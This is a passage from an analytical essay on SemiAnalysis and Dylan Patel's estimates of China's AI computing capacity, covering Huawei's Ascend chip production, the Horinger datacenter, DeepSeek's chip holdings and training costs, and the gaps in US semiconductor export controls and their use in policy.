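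The predicted fall in output was wrong, even allowing for smuggling. Without any foreign HBM, Huawei would still have made 990,000 Ascends, more than in 2025. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei found a way to use it by splitting the work between chips. When a model receives a prompt, it first processes all the tokens together, a stage called prefill, and does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it reads from memory. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits this stage, as it did for GPT-4. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where having half the memory bandwidth of the 910C matters much less, and kept the HBM for chips that write the answer.

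Huawei made more chips but remained far behind Nvidia. The 1.5 million Ascends have the combined computing speed of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips match about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026) put the gap at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is several times as fast as an Ascend.

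### Whether China pooled its chips

Horinger, Huawei's datacenter complex in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of Patel's 2024 argument because it is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs. They estimated from the units' type and size that four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, though one building was not yet running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the equipment now operating at 170 megawatts.

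Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside Horinger. They estimated about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which they rank as the world's largest AI datacenter. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

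By August 2026 the site had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, a fairly large share for one place but far short of the national cluster Patel described. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Even a cluster of that size would be half as large as the American clusters of 2024.

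Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by March 2026. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, and Patel's figure for the 910B implies about 0.4. Pooled together, the chips would equal about 930,000 H100s, close to the 980,000 at the four sites OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. So Patel was roughly right about the hardware, on paper. But pooling on that scale would have taken every Ascend in the country, and Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of more than 930,000 H100s at a single site. Jon Y's objection remains untested because nobody has tried pooling the chips.

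### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has instead pooled chips on a smaller scale. Its CloudMatrix 384, which Patel and colleagues analysed in April 2025, joins 384 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs. A 910C has only about a third of the speed of one of those GPUs, but Huawei uses more than five times as many:

| CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 | |
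|---|---|
| Computing speed | almost double, at 300 quadrillion FLOP per second |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Electricity | 4.1 times |
| Electricity per FLOP | 2.5 times |

Much of the extra electricity goes to connecting the chips. Nvidia fits its 72 GPUs in one rack and links them with copper cable, which uses little power but only works over short distances. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it needs optical links, with 6,912 transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 GPUs in 2022 but dropped it because it was expensive, used a lot of power and was unreliable. Patel and colleagues argue that the design makes more sense in China, which since 2011 has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has.

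Huawei's CloudMatrix uses a lot of electricity, which China has in abundance, but it also uses a lot of HBM, which China is short of. At eight stacks per chip, one CloudMatrix holds 3,072 stacks of HBM, against 576 in Nvidia's rack. That is about three times as many for each unit of computing, although Huawei's stacks are an older and smaller type.

The speeds are theoretical too. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's next system is supposed to connect 8,192 chips, but they won't all be able to exchange data at full speed, so its performance will depend even more on software.

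### DeepSeek's chips and the $6 million

DeepSeek had already made the computing gap a public argument in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI had released. Many people concluded that it had cost less than $6 million. The number comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with a slower data link, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

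2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This is the price of one training run. DeepSeek's report explicitly leaves out earlier research and experiments.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, published at the end of that month, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation: roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Patel defended the 50,000 figure on the Lex Fridman Podcast a few days later and pointed out that the chips were also needed for research.

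Both numbers can be right, because the V3 run used only 2,048 chips, or 4% of the supposed 50,000, for about eight weeks. Patel's two figures for GPT-4, $63 million and $500 million, probably differ so much for a similar reason. Also, so many of the 50,000 chips are H20s that their combined arithmetic speed is only that of about 25,000 H100s.

The 10,000 H100s are the disputed part of the count, because the US had banned their sale to China in 2022. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of them. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis did not show how it arrived at its count, so outsiders have no good way to settle the dispute.

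### Patel's view in August 2026

In August 2026 Patel said China was getting less than 10% of the world's new AI computing, measured in watts, down from 30% to 35% in 2022, while the US was getting 70%. Huawei's output is roughly consistent with this. At Horinger's figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 million Ascends would use about 2.3 gigawatts, or 7% to 8% of the 30 gigawatts Patel expected worldwide in 2026. That leaves little of the 10% for Nvidia chips, and China has many of them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached the country by the end of 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips there at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

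Patel's share also leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained its Seed models in the US on an American cloud. Everlyn and colleagues expect the datacenter capacity that Chinese companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts, not counting hundreds of thousands of GPUs rented from Western clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, which is more than Huawei's output for the year.

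The same report forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026 the US government moved to block Chinese use of chips located just outside China, according to Parekh (2026), a commentator who writes the newsletter *AI*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that datacenter operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

Patel does not think the gap matters much yet. The leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has far more. Anthropic has gigawatts, but it used less than 200 megawatts for the first stage of training Mythos. A Chinese lab could therefore attempt a run approaching that size if it stopped nearly everything else. This helps explain why Chinese models are closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip counts. Patel expects the American advantage to matter more as AI systems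 take over research and labs find ways to put more of their computing into the models themselves.

He also expects Chinese production to rise steeply in 2028, when new SMIC and CXMT factories could supply 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips. He thought 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2029, including some foreign chips, was "completely reasonable", though that might equal only 20 gigawatts of American chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 5 to 10 gigawatts would equal 2.4 million to 4.8 million H100s, whereas Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of about one million in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM. Other Chinese chip designers would add to that, but Patel's forecast still seems to require either much more memory from CXMT or more chips that don't need HBM.

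## Gaps in US export controls and the use of his figures in policy

The new factories in Patel's 2028 forecast will need foreign machines, as SMIC's existing ones did. The US has tried since 2022 to keep such machines out of China's advanced factories, but Patel argues that China still gets most of them, often legally. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, October 2024) estimated that a network of factories tied to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines that year, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer.

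The figure is hard to reconcile with a later one. Spending of $7.3 billion in 2024, after a 27% rise, implies $5.7 billion in 2023 and a two-year total of $13 billion. But in September 2025 Patel and colleagues put Huawei's purchases to date at "over $9B".

### How the machines get in

An overhead track called a "wafer bridge" automatically carries wafers between two of SMIC's factories, so the two can work as one. Only one of them is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a licence. The other officially makes older chips, so it can import all machines except a few, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. Satellite pictures show similar pairs of neighbouring factories elsewhere. Pengjin, an unlisted startup, was building across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. In Shenzhen, Pensun had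 an unlisted factory next to one of SMIC's.

The pictures show how easy it would be to share machines, but they can't show that anyone did. SMIC's output is better evidence. In ChinaTalk's 2023 podcast *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, host Jordan Schneider pointed out that no Chinese factory could make 7nm chips without Western machines and support, and that SMIC was making them at scale. Some of the machines may have come under licences, which Patel said officials handed out "like candy". He also thought the toolmakers' engineers should be able to tell when a customer is making 7nm chips, because the customer would need help depositing 36-nanometre copper lines, which no 14nm process uses.

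American toolmakers also had a legal way around the rules. Lam Research could not ship one kind of etching chamber, essential for 2nm transistors, to China from its American factories, but it could ship the same chamber from Malaysia, even to a listed factory, as long as no American helped make, sell, install or service it. Patel and colleagues say Applied Materials and KLA did the same from Singapore.

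Japan and the Netherlands broadly copied the American bans on particular machines, but not the restrictions on particular Chinese factories. They often took six months to copy a ban, if they did so at all. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile years' worth of equipment, and Patel and colleagues say Japanese suppliers were happy to charge extra for rush orders.

### Memory, dies and finished chips

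The 2022 rules covered factories making DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip. The rules covered CXMT until 2023, when the Commerce Department changed how to calculate half-pitch, which put CXMT's unchanged process a nanometre or two above the limit. Patel and colleagues hint, without giving evidence, that the change may be explained by lobbying from Applied Materials, which had made over $3 billion from CXMT.

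The ban on high-bandwidth memory was flawed in a simpler way, because the department announced it on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues say Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in between, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which is more than all the Ascend chips they expected Huawei to ship in 2025. But they also describe Samsung's rush as lasting "that one quarter", so the seven million may cover three months.

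Some HBM still reached China after the ban, which covered HBM sold by itself but not HBM already packaged with a weak enough processor. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel described a scheme in which the design company Faraday had HBM mounted beside a cheap processor, probably with solder weak enough for the buyer to remove the HBM easily. SemiAnalysis says it reported this privately in January 2025 and publicly later, and that the suppliers' revenues then returned to normal. If this account from Patel's own firm is right, it is the clearest case of his research closing a gap.

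Patel was right that Huawei was getting wafers from TSMC, but he badly underestimated how many. In October 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo and others, a low volume compared with what SMIC made. The 2.9 million dies they later counted would have required at least 36,000 wafers, even if every die worked. By April 2025 Patel was saying that TSMC had made most of Huawei's Ascend dies.

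Patel has also changed his mind about smuggled chips. In October 2024 he said the number was "quite small", but his firm now counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Nanos and colleagues support this with trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, though much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

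Some of those servers could still be legal, because the prices jumped in 2026, the year Washington reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. But other evidence also points to large-scale evasion. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. After years of insisting there was no evidence of smuggling, Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believes it has happened, according to a summary on the Taiwanese site yam News.

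### The rules in December 2026

| Gap | What Washington has done | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted factories beside listed ones | Listed Pensun and others in December 2024; extended the list to affiliates in September 2025 | The affiliates rule is on hold until 10 January 2027 |
| American machines made in Malaysia or Singapore | Extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to many of them in December 2024 | Sales to buyers outside that rule |
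| Slower allied controls | Congress is considering the MATCH Act | Japanese and Dutch exemptions |
| CXMT's memory | Replaced the half-pitch test in December 2024 | CXMT was still unlisted in September 2025 |
| Orders to TSMC through other companies | Listed Sophgo and required more checks on customers in January 2025; tightened them in November 2026 | New front companies |
| HBM shipped before the ban | The ban is now in force | Smuggling, and stock already in China |

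The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the hold on the affiliates rule in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

The largest recent change to US export controls took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any datacenter worldwide that they know will supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million points on the score used for single chips, or about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered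 in the US.

Direct sales to China have become easier. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, recounts that the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July and approved the H200 in December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says such moves sent mixed signals about what the US wants.

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt American controls on chipmaking machines or face penalties. Congress has not passed it. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before the end of the year, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

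### Whether Patel changed his mind

In September 2023, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie) carried the subtitle "US Sanctions Have Failed". It cited Huawei's new 7nm phone chip, the billions of dollars of machines still reaching China, and Nvidia's sales of slightly modified chips there. In October 2024 Patel called the controls "effective" but said they needed stronger enforcement. In September 2025 he said they had been "effective in constraining and limiting" Chinese chip production.

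Patel's views on the controls for finished chips and memory changed less than the rules did. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), written after the October 2023 revision, called the chip restrictions "very strong" and said the changes for machines mattered much less. It also said Nvidia had "no way to really game these rules", which the H20 soon disproved. The 2025 verdict depends on an HBM ban that didn't exist in 2023. China's requests support that verdict, since Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. But Huawei's output then nearly doubled, so the ban seems to have affected which chips Huawei could make more than how many.

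He did change his mind about chipmaking machines. In 2023 he thought the controls weren't limiting SMIC at all and that its yields were good. In 2024 he thought they had slowed SMIC, and that it was about five years behind TSMC with poor yields, especially on large chips. Die size explains part of the difference between his two views of SMIC's yields. The 2023 article cites a rumour that SMIC had 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the usual formula gives a yield of 87% for one-square-centimetre phone chips, but only 39% for Ascend dies and 32% for dies as large as the H100's. By the article's calculation, even a 50% yield would give China more than ten million H100-size dies a year.

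Each time, Patel concluded that the US should tighten the controls. This is consistent if he thinks any rule works only until China adapts to it. It also makes his overall verdicts less useful to a policymaker than his evidence about each kind of control.

### What he would do instead

Patel compares the chip industry to a jigsaw puzzle. If the US takes away one piece, China can concentrate on making it, but he told ChinaTalk that taking away a hundred pieces of a 200-piece puzzle would make the job impossible. By October 2024 he was saying the US should either impose sweeping controls or "chill out".

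Patel and colleagues want the US to treat all Chinese factories as interchangeable, because nobody can control what happens to a machine once it is in the country. Officials would presume that every imported machine was for restricted work until the buyer proved otherwise. They would also restrict components more tightly than machines, and machines more tightly than chips, so that China could not buy the parts and learn to build the rest. In 2024 the rules kept EUV scanners out of China but did not cover the Zeiss optics inside them. Patel and colleagues think fewer than 100 components are as important as those optics.

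Their most drastic option is for the US to control any foreign machine that contains American components or software, as nearly every advanced machine does. US controls normally cover a foreign machine only if American content makes up more than 25% of it. The US already lowered that threshold to zero for some ASML scanners in October 2023, but only for advanced factories. Patel and colleagues claim that a general zero threshold could stop China's expansion immediately and leave existing factories severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months.

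They concede that this would offend allies, especially the Dutch, and that China would retaliate severely. It would also give foreign toolmakers a reason to design their tools without American parts. They still write that the US "must" do it if AI is going to transform the world, but in their closing recommendations they ask the US only to consider it for Huawei's network.

The MATCH Act is already causing diplomatic friction, even though it gives allies time to act first. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to it. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade chief, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe had no leakage. The claim about leakage needn't contradict Patel, whose main complaint about Europe is that it allows too much to be sold legally.

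### The replies

The toolmakers say the controls cost them revenue that pays for research. Two Californian members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, warned the Commerce Department in 2024 that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues replied that the two years under controls had been among the best in the industry's history. Lam lost its largest Chinese customer and recovered within a year.

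But they also say China was the main reason for those profits, because its companies were buying before the gaps closed. The record therefore shows that toolmakers can stay profitable under leaky controls, but it is little evidence of how they would do under the much tighter ones Patel wants. A better guide is JPMorgan's estimate, cited by 葉, that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, a serious loss but well short of a death spiral.

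The toolmakers also argue that foreign rivals will take any business they give up. Patel agrees about the machines that are hardest to make. Only Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron make the etchers needed for the most advanced flash memory, so a ban on Lam alone would shift its Chinese sales to Tokyo Electron. He expects subsidised Chinese companies to win the market for easier machines regardless of US policy. He would let Western companies keep selling the easier machines and restrict the rest jointly with allies.

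**Jon Y** doubts that any controls can stop China's chip industry from progressing, because other technologies develop to fill each gap. In the October 2024 debate he said the controls would succeed only if the Chinese stopped, and "They're not stopping." Patel granted that sanctions had done more than anything else to convince China that semiconductors matter. The Internet Governance Project (2026) makes the same objection as Jon Y to the MATCH Act.

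Patel answers that China wanted self-sufficiency before the controls, and that selling it machines helps it copy them faster. He told ChinaTalk that Huawei and its toolmaking affiliate SiCarrier run wafers through imported machines and their own side by side, then adjust their own to match. Both men could be right, since China can learn from machines it buys and also work harder when it can't buy them. Jon Y's standard is also very demanding, because controls that delay China by several years could be worth having even if they never stop it.

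**Nvidia** argues that tighter controls on finished chips would push China to make its own, while selling to China could keep it dependent on American technology. Patel replies that sales won't change Beijing's aim of self-sufficiency and will only help China until its own production grows. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* supports his emphasis on chipmaking machines. Rhodium expects the US to have 12 times China's computing power in 2027 if it enforces strict limits on selling and renting chips to China. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

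### Which chips to sell, and where

In October 2024 Patel said the US should let China buy chips slightly better than those it could build, so that China would have less reason to build its own. He thought the rules did the opposite, because the chipmaking machines China imported could make better chips than Nvidia could legally sell it. When the US banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, he conceded that the ban might have been necessary but said the US should have banned the machines first.

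By September 2025 the question was whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of the B300 at perhaps half the price. Patel and colleagues accepted sales of the H20 but opposed the B30A, since a Chinese company could buy twice as many to match the B300's performance. They would allow better chips only once China could ship large numbers of chips competitive with an improved H20. That test is imprecise because chips can be compared on more than one measure. On Epoch AI's figures, a 910C already has about five times the arithmetic speed of an H20, while the H20 has much better software.

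He is much more relaxed about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US can monitor rented chips, profit from them and cut off access almost instantly. This resembles Nvidia's argument about dependence, except that the chips stay outside China. Patel and colleagues opposed a bill against remote access and preferred controls like the MATCH Act and "Biden style diffusion rules". A week later the Commerce Department restricted remote access and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

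That rule, from January 2025, would have sorted countries worldwide into licensing tiers for advanced chips. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries, including the Gulf states, would have faced caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the same week agreed to large AI datacenter projects with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, including a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Exports to both countries still need licences. Both the deals and Patel's case for renting depend on the US being able to monitor chips abroad and keep control of who uses them.

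### How others use the numbers

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia relies partly on SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's wafers. Epoch presents its totals as uncertain estimates, but a policymaker who sees similar figures from both organisations could easily assume they were reached independently. This matters little for the Huawei comparison, because even if Huawei had made twice as many chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would rise by only about a sixth, and Nvidia would still be more than 20 times ahead.

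The GPT-4 estimate has become a unit of measurement. Lee, for example, measures Microsoft's Fairwater site in "GPT-4-scale" training runs, which makes an abstract number easier to picture. Readers who see the unit no longer see that the estimate came from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. An error in the estimate would change the number of runs without affecting comparisons between datacenters.

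The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is between the two thresholds. This supports the common description of the EU threshold as covering models of GPT-4's generation and the US threshold as aimed at their successors.

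The estimate is good enough to place GPT-4 between the European and American thresholds. The true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to fall below the European one. Even if the model had the one trillion parameters that Semafor reported and used all of them for each of 13 trillion tokens, training would have taken 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, still under the American threshold. The leak is much weaker support for choosing an exact threshold between the two, where a twofold error could change which models the law covers.
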